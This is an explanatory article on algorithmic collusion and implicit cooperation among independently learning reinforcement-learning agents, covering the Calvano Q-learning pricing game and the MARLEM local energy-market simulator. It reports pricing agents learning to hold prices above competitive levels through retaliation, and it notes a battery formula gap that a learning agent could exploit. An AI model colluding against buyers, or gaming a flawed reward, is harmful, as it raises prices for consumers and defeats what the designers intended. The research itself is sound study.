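# Implicit cooperation among independently learning agents in simulated markets

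## What implicit cooperation means in a simulated market

Implicit cooperation occurs when several agents, without exchanging messages or making an agreement, act in ways that leave them better off together than if each only chose its best immediate option. Economists have long studied it among firms that keep prices high without meeting. More recently, the topic has also come up for computer programs. When several programs learn by trial and error in a simulated market, each from its own rewards, the outcome often looks cooperative.

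Two cases serve as running examples. In the first, two programs sell rival products. In each period, both set a price at the same time, then each observes the other's price and earns its own profit. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, ran such pairs until their behaviour stopped changing. Prices typically settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one, although nobody had instructed the programs to collude and they had no channel for communication.

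In the other case, eight energy users share a local electricity network and trade energy in a local market. Each is larger than a household but smaller than a power station, such as a commercial building with solar panels and a battery. In *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation*, Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera (2026) trained agents of this kind to balance supply and demand with no central controller and no negotiation, using a simulator the same group had described in *MARLEM* (2026). Competition economists regard the result in the first case as a danger to buyers, whereas the energy researchers are trying to bring this one about.

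### Learning by trial and error

Both cases rest on reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The state then changes and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to raise the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward once for every period of delay. At δ = 0.95, which Calvano and colleagues use, a profit twenty periods away counts for about 36% of the same profit today. If the probabilities of each reward and each next state depend only on the current state and action, and those probabilities never change, the problem is a stationary Markov decision process.

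The sellers learn by tabular Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for exactly such problems. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every state and a column for every price it could charge. The state is simply the pair of prices from the period before. The cell Q(s, a) holds the seller's current estimate of the discounted profit it will earn by charging price a in state s and choosing well from then on. After each period the seller revises the one cell it has just used:

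new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the profit just earned, s′ is the state that follows, and the maximum is over all prices a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate. Suppose a cell's value is 5.00, the seller earns 0.30, and the highest value in the next row is 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the bracketed term equals 0.30 + 4.94 = 5.24, and the cell's new value is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24 = 5.036. The method is slow because each update changes only one cell.

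A seller that always charged the price with the highest estimate would never learn how well the others perform. The program therefore picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues start with purely random choices and let ε shrink towards zero. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning reaches the optimal policy for a single agent in a stationary problem, provided it tries every action in every state often enough. The energy agents choose continuous quantities and prices, so they use neural networks instead of a table, but they learn through the same loop of trial, reward and adjustment.

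### Several learners at once

The simplest way to put many agents in one market is independent learning, in which each agent runs a single-agent algorithm on its own observations and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. Energy papers call this decentralised training, decentralised execution (DTDE). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends it for its simplicity but warns that its implicit assumption of a stationary environment is false.

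*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) shows that an agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process if every other agent's policy is fixed. The agent can then average over the others' actions as it would over any other randomness in its environment, and its optimal policy is by definition a best response to their policies. This equivalence fails if the others keep learning. For example, seller A may have learned that charging 1.80 is profitable when both sellers charged 1.80 last time. If seller B then explores and finds that 1.70 earns it more, A's estimate for 1.80 reflects a policy that B no longer follows. As A corrects that estimate, B's new estimate becomes outdated too.

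Independent learners face non-stationarity, but its source differs from the single-agent case, where the environment itself changes. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) explains that when several agents learn, the environment's rules can stay constant while two situations that look identical to an agent lead to different results, because the other agents have changed their strategies in between. Salazar-Peña and colleagues describe an example from energy markets, in which independent learners all discover the same cheap hour, charge their batteries in it together, and create a new peak in demand that wipes out the saving.

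The 1992 guarantee therefore no longer applies in the pricing case. Two Q-learners are not guaranteed to converge, or to converge on policies that are best responses to each other, so Calvano and colleagues check both after the fact. A stable high price might be a joint strategy, or it might just be where the two learners happened to stop changing their policies.

### What an agent sees, and whose reward it earns

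An agent faces partial observability when its observations do not reveal the whole state. This is less of a problem for the two sellers, since each sees the other's last price. An energy user sees its own battery, forecasts and profit, some public market figures such as the last clearing price, and shared signals, which are system-wide figures like grid congestion that every agent observes. It does not see its neighbours' batteries. A lone agent with a partial view can manage by keeping a running probability for each possible hidden state. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is not enough with several agents, because what a neighbour does next depends on what that neighbour has observed, so an agent would also need beliefs about what the others have observed and what they believe it has observed.

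Two formal models cover this situation. In a partially observable stochastic game, every agent has its own observations and its own reward function. A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is the special case in which all the reward functions are equal. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives this definition, and the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that a Dec-POMDP can therefore capture only cooperative behaviour. Strictly speaking, agents with separate profit accounts play the stochastic game, but energy papers use "Dec-POMDP" for both models. Salazar-Peña and colleagues, for example, use the term for agents they describe as self-interested, each with its own reward.

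If agents share one reward, there is a best joint policy, and cooperating just means performing well. With separate rewards there are only equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, and the agents may or may not cooperate. The energy design falls between these cases because it links each agent's own reward to system-level outcomes. The more weight those outcomes carry in the reward, the closer the game is to a team problem, and the less the agents' cooperation needs explaining.

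Even a fully shared reward does not guarantee a good result. Garrido-Merchán gives a game with two agents and two actions in which both agents earn a large sum K if they both choose action 1, earn nothing if they both choose action 0, and take a loss if their choices differ. Both choosing 0 is an equilibrium, since an agent that switched alone would cause the loss. Independent learners can get stuck there even though their interests don't conflict.

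### Two benchmarks and an index

A price is supracompetitive if it is above the competitive benchmark, which is the Nash equilibrium price of the one-shot game. At that equilibrium, neither seller could earn more in the current period by changing its price while the other's stayed the same. In the pricing game, the equilibrium price is about 1.473. The other benchmark is the monopoly price, about 1.925, which maximises the two sellers' combined profit.

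Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, place an observed average price between the two with the collusion index:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

An average price of 1.775 gives (1.775 − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473) = 0.302 / 0.452, or about 0.67, on a scale where 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 is monopoly.

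Calvano and colleagues use the same construction with profits in place of prices, which gives a different value for the same outcome. Profit is almost flat near the monopoly price, so the last part of the price increase adds little. If both sellers charge 1.775, each earns about 0.322 per period under the game's demand function, against 0.223 at the Nash price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. They capture roughly 87% of the available extra profit at a price only two thirds of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. A gap between one paper's price index and another's profit index therefore may not reflect a real difference in results.

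### How a threat can hold a price up

The monopoly price is not stable in a single period. If its rival charges the monopoly price of 1.925, a seller that can choose any price does best by charging about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.337 to about 0.412. When the market repeats, the seller also has to consider how the rival will respond.

James Friedman worked out the classic version in 1971. Under a trigger strategy each firm keeps to the high price until anyone departs from it, and then both revert to the one-shot Nash price for good. Write C for the per-period profit from cooperating, D for the profit in the one period of undercutting, and N for the Nash profit. Undercutting does not pay when

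C / (1 − δ) ≥ D + δN / (1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).

With the profits above, the threshold is 0.075 / 0.189, or about 0.4, which matches the figure Calvano and colleagues give. At their δ of 0.95, keeping to the monopoly price forever is worth about 6.7, while undercutting once and then earning Nash profits is worth about 4.6. Collusion is therefore available to these sellers in theory, but they may not find it by trial and error.

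Milder punishments sustain cooperation only when players are more patient. Garrido-Merchán shows this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. A permanent trigger sustains cooperation when δ is at least 1/2. Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and so punishes for a single round, requires δ of at least 2/3. At δ = 0.6, a partner facing tit-for-tat does better by alternating between defection and cooperation (7.81) than by always cooperating (7.5). Testing whether a threat works therefore requires checking more than one way of cheating.

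A threat must also be credible, since a price war hurts the firm that wages it. Friedman's threat is credible because Nash prices are already each firm's best reply to the other. Dilip Abreu's 1988 penal codes allow for other punishments. Any deviation starts a calibrated punishment phase, and refusing to carry out one's part counts as a deviation and restarts the phase. Drawing on this tradition, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require that a punishment scheme respond to departures from a prescribed path in order to make them unprofitable, and that carrying out the response be the best thing to do under the scheme.

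The theory also predicts when collusion should be impossible. A seller with no memory of past prices cannot punish a rival for them, and a seller with δ = 0 has no reason to fear punishment. In other cases, the theory doesn't predict a particular outcome. By the folk theorem of repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any division of profits that leaves each better off than the worst the others could impose. A finding that two agents "reached an equilibrium" therefore gives little information about which outcome they reached.

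### Who gains and who pays

Papers in this field often use "cooperation", "coordination" and "collusion" interchangeably. Asking who benefits from each, and who loses, helps to distinguish them.

Coordination means only that the agents' actions fit together. Two drivers who both keep left are coordinated, and both gain without giving anything up. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents score a point whenever they send the same symbol. One training run may settle on "always 0" and another on "always 1". The agents within each run are fully coordinated and score perfectly, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores nothing, because each has learned only a habit.

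Cooperation also requires agents to pass up an immediate gain at the others' expense because all of them do better that way. The seller that charges 1.925 and earns 0.337, when it could earn 0.412 this period, is cooperating with its rival. It is also colluding, since collusion is cooperation among sellers that raises prices at the buyers' expense. Calvano and colleagues use a stricter definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, under which collusion requires a reward-punishment scheme that gives firms the incentive to keep prices up. Under that definition, high prices alone do not prove collusion.

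Salazar-Peña and colleagues define implicit cooperation as coordinated behaviour among self-interested agents that satisfies both their individual economic objectives and the collective constraints of the grid. This is looser than the economists' definition because it does not require anyone to pass up a gain. If the reward already penalises congestion, an agent that avoids congestion may just be maximising its reward in each period. The beneficiaries also differ, since a balanced grid benefits the users and the network operator without making buyers outside the arrangement pay for it. The market itself does not guarantee this outcome, however. The agents are large enough to move the local price, so battery owners who learned to hold back energy together until the price rose would be colluding in the ordinary sense.

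### One outcome, several possible causes

A difficulty throughout the subject is that the same price, or the same balanced grid, can come about in different ways. Two sellers may charge 1.775 because each has learned that undercutting brings retaliation, or because exploration ended before either discovered how profitable undercutting would be. Calvano and colleagues raise this worry about earlier work in which learning programs also kept prices up by restricting output, even though they had no memory and so could not punish anyone.

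The rules of the market can also contribute to results that look cooperative. The simulated sellers pick from a short list of prices that doesn't include the exact Nash price. If both choose the next price up, the profit index is about 12% even if neither has learned anything like cooperation. In the energy market, when the distribution company buys surplus energy for less than it sells energy, any local trade at a price between the two leaves both parties better off. Some local trading would therefore occur even among agents that don't consider the grid. If the agents' reward also includes the grid's condition, a good balance has at least three possible explanations.

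Lopes de Moraes and De Losso state that agents' behaviour in normal operation cannot, by itself, identify the mechanism that produced it. To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers have to intervene by forcing a price change, swapping partners or computing what an agent could have earned by doing something else.

Researchers explain the outcomes in three ways. Some argue that the agents learn a strategy of rewarding restraint and punishing undercutting, much as Friedman's firms do. Others argue that high prices are a by-product of learning that occurs when agents stop exploring before they find profitable deviations. The energy researchers treat cooperation as something an engineer designs by choosing which signals the agents share and what their rewards include.

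## How the simulated markets work

A simulated market is a program that repeatedly collects an action from every agent, applies the market's rules, calculates each agent's reward and returns new observations. In the pricing game, the rules consist of one demand formula, so the simulation needs little code. The energy market needs much more, because the program must also model the solar panels and batteries that supply the energy agents sell, and the limited capacity of the lines that carry it.

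### The pricing game

Calvano and colleagues use logit demand, a formula that economists also fit to data from real industries. Each buyer picks product 1, product 2 or neither. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of buyers who pick product 1 is

q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ)]

Here a is the quality of each product, set to 2 for both, and a₀ is the appeal of buying neither, set to 0. The parameter μ, set to 0.25, measures how different the two products seem to buyers. As μ approaches zero, the products become interchangeable and everyone who buys picks the cheaper one. Each seller's cost per unit is 1, so seller 1 earns a profit of (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

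When both sellers charge 1.78, each serves about 41% of buyers and earns 0.323. If seller 1 then drops its price to 1.70, its share rises to 49% and its profit to 0.345, while seller 2's share falls to 36% and its profit to 0.279. Most of seller 1's new customers come from seller 2, and the rest would otherwise have bought nothing.

The sellers choose from 15 equally spaced prices between 1.43 and 1.97. These prices cover the range from the Nash price to the monopoly price, plus 10% of that range at each end, in steps of just under 0.04. Each state records both sellers' last prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states, and each seller's table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells.

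Each cell starts at the average profit its price would earn against a rival that picks prices at random, multiplied by 1/(1 − δ), which is 20 at the discount factor of δ = 0.95. That average doesn't depend on the previous period's prices, so all 225 rows start out identical. Neither seller therefore reacts at first to what the other just charged, and any later reaction has to be learned.

A session begins in a random state, and each period then runs as follows:

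1. Each seller explores with probability ε and otherwise charges the highest-valued price in the current row, taking the lowest if there is a tie.
2. The demand formula gives both sellers' sales and profits.
3. Each seller updates the one cell it used, with a learning rate of 0.15.
4. The two new prices become the next state.

The exploration rate is ε = e^(−βt), where t is the number of periods. In the setting that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, β is 0.000004, so a seller picks at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods and less than 2% of the time after a million. Over a whole session, a seller visits each cell about 20 times through random choice alone.

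The session stops when, for both sellers, the highest-valued price in each of the 225 states has stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. Otherwise, it stops after a billion periods. One experiment consists of 1,000 such sessions. Prices can still vary once the policies are stable. In more than a third of sessions, the final policies lead the sellers through a repeating cycle of prices. Calvano and colleagues note that sessions settle only once exploration has nearly stopped.

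Lopes de Moraes and De Losso keep the same demand, prices and table but change the training schedule. They train 1,024 pairs for exactly two million periods each, moving each pair to a random state every 10,000 periods. To check whether these changes cause their results, they train five more pairs under the original rules.

In the basic game, demand and costs never change, no competitor enters, neither seller can run out of stock, and buyers never wait for a better price. Calvano and colleagues relax some of these simplifications in further runs, with more sellers, unequal costs and uncertain demand. They also assume that each seller immediately sees its rival's exact price, and defend this by noting that Amazon's software interface lets sellers look up current and past prices.

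Simulated periods are harder to translate into real time. With learning settings in the middle of the range tested, a session took 850,000 periods on average. Two real sellers would need about 19 months to get through that many if they changed prices every minute, and more than 2,000 years if they changed them daily.

### One trading hour in MARLEM

In the energy simulator, each agent is located at a point on an electricity network. It has a forecast of its own generation and demand for the hour, and it may own a battery. Its policy produces an order that specifies a price, a quantity, whether to buy or sell, and a preferred partner. The order can name another agent or the network operator as the partner, or leave the partner open.

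The program first checks that the order is feasible. It brings the price and quantity within the market's bounds and then applies two physical limits:

most an agent can sell = max(0, generation − demand) + energy available in the battery

most an agent can buy = max(0, demand − generation) + free space in the battery

A battery's charge must stay between a minimum and a maximum, which are 10% and 90% of capacity in the demonstration that accompanies *MARLEM*. The energy it can supply is the current charge minus the minimum, and the energy it can still store is the maximum minus the current charge.

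Matching then takes place in three stages. The program first matches agents that have named each other as preferred partners. The remaining orders enter a double auction, in which both buyers and sellers state prices. The program ranks buyers from the highest price down and sellers from the lowest price up, and matches them as long as the buyer's price is at least the seller's. If prices tie, the agent with the better reputation score goes first. Finally, the network operator fills any remaining orders, buying at a low price and selling at a high one.

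The agents can't negotiate, and choosing a partner is the closest they come to communicating. Two agents that keep naming each other trade before everyone else. The reputation score could also influence how agents set prices, because one of its three components measures how far an agent's price is from the market's clearing price. Agents whose prices are close to the clearing price may therefore gain a small advantage unrelated to the state of the grid.

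Under the simplest pricing rule, a matched pair trades at the midpoint of their two prices:

trade price = (buyer's price + seller's price) / 2

Researchers can replace the midpoint rule with others, such as always using the seller's price. *MARLEM* lists Nash bargaining as a separate alternative, but this rule adds half the gap between the two prices to the seller's price, which always gives the midpoint too.

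Suppose a seller generates 50 kWh in an hour and uses 20. Its 100 kWh battery is half full, and it can sell at most 70 kWh, with 30 from surplus generation and 40 from the battery. It offers 50 kWh at 12 cents per kWh. A buyer without a battery needs 45 kWh and generates 5, so it can buy at most 40 kWh, and it bids 18 cents per kWh for all 40. Neither has named the other, so they trade in the auction, where the buyer gets 40 kWh at 15 cents per kWh, for $6.00. If the operator pays 8 cents per kWh and charges 22, the seller would have received $3.20 from the operator for the same energy, and the buyer would have paid it $8.80. Each is therefore $2.80 better off. The seller's remaining 10 kWh go to the operator for 80 cents.

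After matching, the program updates the batteries. Charging and discharging both lose energy:

charge after charging = old charge + energy in × charging efficiency

charge after discharging = old charge − energy out / discharging efficiency

The seller delivered 50 kWh, 30 from its spare solar output and 20 from its battery. At 95% efficiency, delivering 20 kWh from the battery uses 20 / 0.95 = 21.1 kWh of stored energy, so the battery drops from 50 to 28.9 kWh.

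The published formulas contain a small gap. The selling limit ignores the discharge loss, and the battery update keeps the charge from falling below its minimum. The seller in the example could therefore have sold all 40 kWh available in its battery at once and lost only 40 kWh of charge, although a real battery would have delivered only 38 kWh from that charge. If the code follows the formulas exactly, a learning agent could profit from emptying its battery at once.

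Next come the power lines. The program finds the shortest path through the network between buyer and seller, and adds the traded quantity, adjusted for losses, to the flow on every line along it. The loss grows in proportion to both the distance and the quantity. Each line then has a congestion ratio:

congestion = flow on the line / capacity of the line

If a line with a capacity of 200 kWh per hour already carries 80 kWh per hour, the 40 kWh trade raises its ratio of load to capacity from 0.4 to 0.6, ignoring losses. The operator also charges fees for distance, congestion and other strains on the network. By default, the congestion fee starts at 80% of capacity.

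At the end of each hour, the program calculates the system-wide figures used in the agents' shared signals and rewards, updates the reputation scores and sends out new observations. It also records the trades on a simulated blockchain, but this record does not affect who trades or at what price.

MARLEM's model of the grid is simplified. When a network has several routes between two points, MARLEM sends all the electricity along the shortest, although real electricity would spread over all of them. It also adds every trade to a line's load, even though real flows in opposite directions cancel out. It estimates voltage drop from distance alone, to charge a fee, and doesn't solve for the voltage at each point. A low congestion figure in MARLEM is therefore only rough evidence that a real network could handle the same trades.

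### Three ways to train the agents

MARLEM can train the same agents in three ways, which differ in how much information the agents share during training and afterwards.

The most centralised design uses a single policy for all agents, which energy papers call centralised training, centralised execution (CTCE). The policy receives all the agents' observations and issues all their orders. With eight agents and four parts to an order, it chooses 32 values every hour. In the pricing game, the equivalent would be one program that sets both prices to maximise joint profit. That program would be a monopolist, so a high price would be expected. *MARLEM* treats central control as a theoretical upper bound on performance, but the controller also has to learn its policy, so its result is a benchmark rather than a proven maximum.

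In centralized training with decentralized execution (CTDE), each agent has two neural networks. The actor chooses actions from the agent's own observations. The critic, used only in training, estimates how good those actions are from information about all the agents. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, in the documentation for the electricity-market simulator ASSUME, explains that because the critic receives every agent's actions, it can account for their effect on one agent's reward, so they no longer look like unexplained changes in the environment.

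The trained agents act without exchanging information, but their training has already used private data. Salazar-Peña and colleagues object that a central critic needs every agent's costs, battery levels and preferences. Two competing firms that trained their pricing programs this way would first have to pool confidential data, so it would be hard to say that they had arrived at a high price without communicating.

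Independent learning (DTDE) uses no central policy or critic. The two sellers in the pricing game learn this way, as do MARLEM's agents in their decentralised setting. However, someone still has to gather data from the whole market to produce the shared signals MARLEM's agents receive, so "decentralised" describes only how they learn and act.

Independent learning can be difficult to get working. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) reviews two earlier studies. In one, learning with a central critic was more computationally efficient than independent learning. In the other, independent learners reached the competitive equilibrium of a simple electricity market, but only after the researchers had searched extensively for suitable learning settings. If the settings can determine whether agents end up competing, a result from one set of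 settings is weak evidence about independent learners in general.

### How other simulators compare

In its own comparison of frameworks, *MARLEM* is the only one to combine a replaceable market mechanism, a detailed grid and full support for independent learning. The comparison omits at least one similar framework, a local market called ALEX that Zhang (2023) had already built in *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Local Transactive Energy Market for Distributed Energy Resources*. In ALEX, independent learning agents trade through a double auction, and a linked program calculates the effect on the network.

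Three other energy simulators differ more from MARLEM. ASSUME models wholesale markets, where power stations sell in bulk. CityLearn models buildings that can shift their energy use to different times. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Modeling, Simulating, and Optimizing Energy Markets* (Levy, Segev and colleagues, 2026) presents Energy-Net, in which the system operator is itself a learning agent.

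| Simulator | How agents trade | Grid | Independent learning | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing game | Sellers post prices to buyers | None | Yes | Entry, stock limits, patient buyers |
| MARLEM | Preferred partners, double auction, then network operator | Shortest-path flows and losses | Yes | Full power-flow and voltage calculation |
| ALEX | Double auction | Power flow calculated from the trades | Yes | Learned battery control, since batteries follow fixed rules |
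| ASSUME 0.6.0 | Wholesale auctions | Optional clearing within line limits | Standard method uses a central critic | Focus on trade between neighbours |
| CityLearn | No market between buildings | No line limits | Only in execution, according to *MARLEM* | Trade and congestion |
| Energy-Net | Agents buy from and sell to the operator | Total supply and demand | Yes, with policies trained in turn | Trade between agents |

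Whether a simulator supports independent learning depends largely on the training code that a researcher attaches to it. If a simulator gives every agent its own observation and reward, independent learners can in principle use it. *MARLEM* applies this reasoning to Grid2Op, a transmission network simulator that it labels "paradigm-agnostic", but rules out independent learning for ASSUME. ASSUME's standard algorithm relies on central critics, but its *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* explains that users can choose which algorithm to run, so the central critic is part of the supplied method and not of the market model.

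ASSUME has also changed quickly. According to its *Release Notes*, version 0.6.0 came out in March 2026. The previous version, from December 2025, added a market-clearing method that solves an optimal power flow problem, which means it finds the best set of trades that the lines can physically carry. In this respect ASSUME is stricter than MARLEM, which matches orders first and calculates line flows afterwards. ALEX also calculates flows after trading. Zhang deliberately treats a well-functioning network as a possible result of efficient trading, and tests this on a circuit with built-in voltage problems. Local trading combined with batteries removed all of these problems.

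Zhang's results also raise a doubt about the midpoint rule. Zhang compares several ways of settling trades and concludes that agents learn prices that reflect supply and demand only if the auction meets two conditions. It must be truthful, meaning that nobody gains by misstating what energy is worth to them, and it must never pay out more than it takes in. Midpoint pricing fails the first condition. In the worked example, the buyer could have bid 15 cents instead of 18, still made the trade and paid 13.5 cents per kWh. MARLEM agents that learn to bid low may be responding to this incentive rather than to other agents' behaviour.

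The simulators also differ in what agents can find out about each other, which affects whether they could retaliate. Sellers in the pricing game see each other's last price, while a MARLEM agent knows everyone's reputation score but not who submitted which order. A power station in ASSUME bases its bids on forecasts of prices and demand and on its own capacity and costs. In Energy-Net, a battery owner sees the operator's current prices and the state of its own equipment. An agent in any of these three energy markets might notice that prices had fallen but not be able to tell who was responsible.

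*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a financial market in which learning agents trade on private information about an asset's value. Each agent chooses how much to buy or sell, and the price responds to the combined orders of the agents and of traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons. An agent therefore has to infer what its rivals did from a noisy price. Unlike a simulated electricity market, the model has no grid or batteries, so it tests collusion among agents that cannot see each other's orders without those complications.

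None of these designs shows how closely the learned behaviour matches a real market. ASSUME offers the most direct comparison with data. In one example for 2019, its simulated hourly prices differ from historical prices by an average of €6.52 per MWh. *MARLEM* leaves calibration against real networks to future work. Even a good match on price wouldn't show why the agents behave as they do. According to ASSUME's documentation, high total rewards can come from chance coordination, so its final evaluation uses the last policies the agents learned rather than those that earned the most during training.

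## The view that agents learn to reward and punish

Calvano and colleagues argue that their sellers keep prices high because they have learned that undercutting each other costs more than it earns, which is also why Friedman's firms keep prices high. High prices alone would not establish this, so most of their evidence is about how trained sellers respond when something disturbs the price.

An earlier experiment had shown why such evidence was necessary. In 2008 the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak simulated Q-learning sellers in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. The sellers produced less than the one-shot Nash quantity, which kept the price up, and they called this collusion. But Waltman and Kaymak also simulated sellers that had no memory of past actions and were programmed to maximize only current profit. These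 sellers produced even less than the sellers with memory, so something other than the threat of punishment may also have kept the price up when sellers had memory.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, suggest that Waltman and Kaymak's sellers stopped exploring too soon. The sellers' choices were random at first but became less random quickly enough to undermine learning.

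### How much the sellers gain

In their 2020 experiments, Calvano and colleagues tested 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, with 1,000 sessions for each. The average profit index is between 70% and 90% for all of them, so the result does not depend on choosing favorable settings. In the combination they study most closely, the index is 85%.

The sellers coordinate in different ways from session to session. Both charge the same constant price in 28% of sessions, and in another 37% their prices are constant but unequal. The rest end in cycles, mostly between two prices. Profits vary much less. The average profit index is 87% when both sellers charge one constant price and 79% when they cycle through three or more.

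Profits also begin to rise long before exploration ends. Random prices are above the Nash price on average, so some early profit comes from exploration alone. To allow for this, Calvano and colleagues calculate what the sellers would earn if they charged roughly the Nash price whenever they weren't exploring. Actual profits soon exceed that figure, and the gap widens. This is some evidence against the idea that prices are high only because exploration happened to end when they were high.

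### What happens after a forced price cut

In the impulse-response test, the researchers take a trained pair of sellers, force one to cut its price for a single period and then let both follow their learned policies. Suppose sellers A and B have settled on a price of 1.78, the most common outcome among pairs that charge the same price. Each earns 0.323 per period.

In period 1 the researchers force A down to 1.62, the most profitable price on the list against a rival charging 1.78. B has had no chance to react, so it still charges 1.78. A's profit rises to 0.355 and B's falls to 0.236.

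In period 2, B cuts its price by 13% on average, to about 1.54. A could return to 1.78 but lowers its price to about 1.56. At those prices A earns only about 0.25. Both sellers then raise their prices gradually and return to 1.78 after about six periods.

Without the cut, A's expected profit would have been 0.323 in every period, worth 0.323 / (1 − 0.95) = 6.46 at its discount factor. The cut raises A's profit by 0.032 in period 1, but lowers it by about 0.07 in period 2 and by smaller amounts until prices recover. On average, a cut from 1.78 to 1.62 lowers A's discounted profit by about 3%, or 0.2 in this example. The cut is unprofitable in 97% of the sessions that settled at 1.78.

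In their article, Calvano and colleagues report that more than 95% of price cuts across all sessions were unprofitable, but in its online appendix they give 93.6%. The difference may arise because the article's breakdown covers only pairs that settled on a common price.

B might lower its price after A's cut only to win back customers, not to punish A. In the 2019 working paper, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues answer this objection by pointing to A's price in period 2. B had just charged 1.78. If B were to stay at that price, A's most profitable price for the period would be about 1.61, but A charges 1.56. This lower price makes more sense if A's policy has adapted to B's coming cut.

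Calvano and colleagues also draw an argument from small forced cuts. When they force A to cut its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, B still drops to about 1.54, and A falls to about 1.55. Prices therefore move further from their usual level before they return to it. They argue that a punishment would produce this pattern, whereas a system that drifted back mechanically would not. They also find that profits tend to be higher in settings with harsher punishments, with a correlation of 0.76.

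The learned response is milder than Friedman's permanent trigger, which never appears in their sessions. They attribute this to how the sellers learn. While both are still exploring, one will eventually undercut the other by accident, and a permanent trigger would then keep both at low prices until they happened to try higher prices at the same time. The sellers' behaviour is closer to Abreu's schemes, in which a short price war precedes a return to cooperation. But B's price of 1.54 is still well above the Nash price of 1.473, so the punishment is weaker than it could be. Prices also recover gradually instead of all at once.

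Cooperation also resumes after other disturbances. In 92% of sessions, the sellers' policies lead back to the usual prices from all 225 possible states, including those in which both sellers have cut their prices. Calvano and colleagues regard this as robust cooperation, but critics argue that a return to the usual prices from every state is poor evidence that the sellers are responding to cheating.

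### Whether the sellers could have done better

A forced cut tests only one deviation at a time. To check all the alternatives, Calvano and colleagues fix one seller's final policy, calculate the true value of every price in every state for the other seller, and compare the best policy with the one that seller learned.

The first test covers only the states that the pair visits once its prices have settled. In 50.5% of sessions, both sellers are playing a best response in those states, so the pair is in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Across all sessions, sellers lose an average of 0.2% of discounted profit by not playing a best response, and the average is no more than 1.2% at any combination of settings. Some of the remaining error comes from the price list, because a seller whose ideal price falls between two entries may pick the wrong one.

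The average profit index is 85.4% for sessions in equilibrium and 84.9% for all sessions. High prices therefore don't seem to depend on sellers overlooking better options, since sellers in equilibrium overlook none. This is probably the strongest evidence for the view, though Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculate much larger gains from deviating in their own trained pairs.

The sellers do less well in states they rarely visit. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect, and its threats are credible, if each player's policy is a best response in every state, including those that arise only after someone has cheated. Calvano and colleagues found such equilibria in fewer than 2% of sessions in the working paper, which used somewhat different learning settings, and the published appendix reports that they almost never occur. The loss from not playing a best response averages 1.8% over all 225 states.

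Calvano and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the sellers learn by trial and error and get little practice in those states. A frozen program's threat may also work without being credible in the theoretical sense, because the program will carry it out whether or not doing so is profitable. But a program that is still learning could eventually learn that a particular punishment is too costly and drop it.

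### Taking away the reason to collude

Calvano and colleagues test whether fear of retaliation keeps prices high by retraining the sellers with lower discount factors, which make them more short-sighted. If sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation, prices should fall when retaliation no longer matters to them. If they have instead failed to learn how profitable undercutting is, being short-sighted should not help them discover it.

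As δ falls to 0.35, the profit index drops smoothly from over 80% to 16%, only slightly above the 12% that the price list alone can produce. The decline begins well before δ reaches Friedman's threshold of about 0.4.

As δ falls below 0.35, the index rises slightly, which the theory does not predict. Calvano and colleagues attribute this to a side effect of the learning rule. Once estimates have settled, the weight of new information relative to old is roughly α(1 − δ). With α = 0.15, this weight is 0.0075 at δ = 0.95 and twenty times as large, 0.15, at δ = 0. The test therefore changes how fast the sellers revise their estimates as well as how much they value future profits, so the fall in prices may not be due to impatience alone.

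Removing the sellers' memory, and with it their ability to punish, similarly lowers the index to 18.5%. Because the sellers price almost competitively when competitive pricing is the only equilibrium, Calvano and colleagues conclude that they must have learned more sophisticated strategies when their prices stay high. However, a seller without memory has only 15 values to learn, compared with 3,375 in the basic game, and success at the easier task does not guarantee success at the harder one.

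The appendix reports how the main measures change in other versions of the game:

| Version | Profit index | Sessions in Nash equilibrium | Forced cut does not pay | Length of punishment (periods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 85% | 51% | 94% | 6 |
| Three sellers | 64% | 18% | 88% | 12 |
| Three sellers, more exploration | 75% | 31% | 91% | 8 |
| Four sellers | 56% | 72% | 90% | 18 |
| Two sellers, two-period memory | 57% | 37% | 44% | 24 |
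| Third seller enters and leaves at random | 58% | 5% | 43% | 10 |

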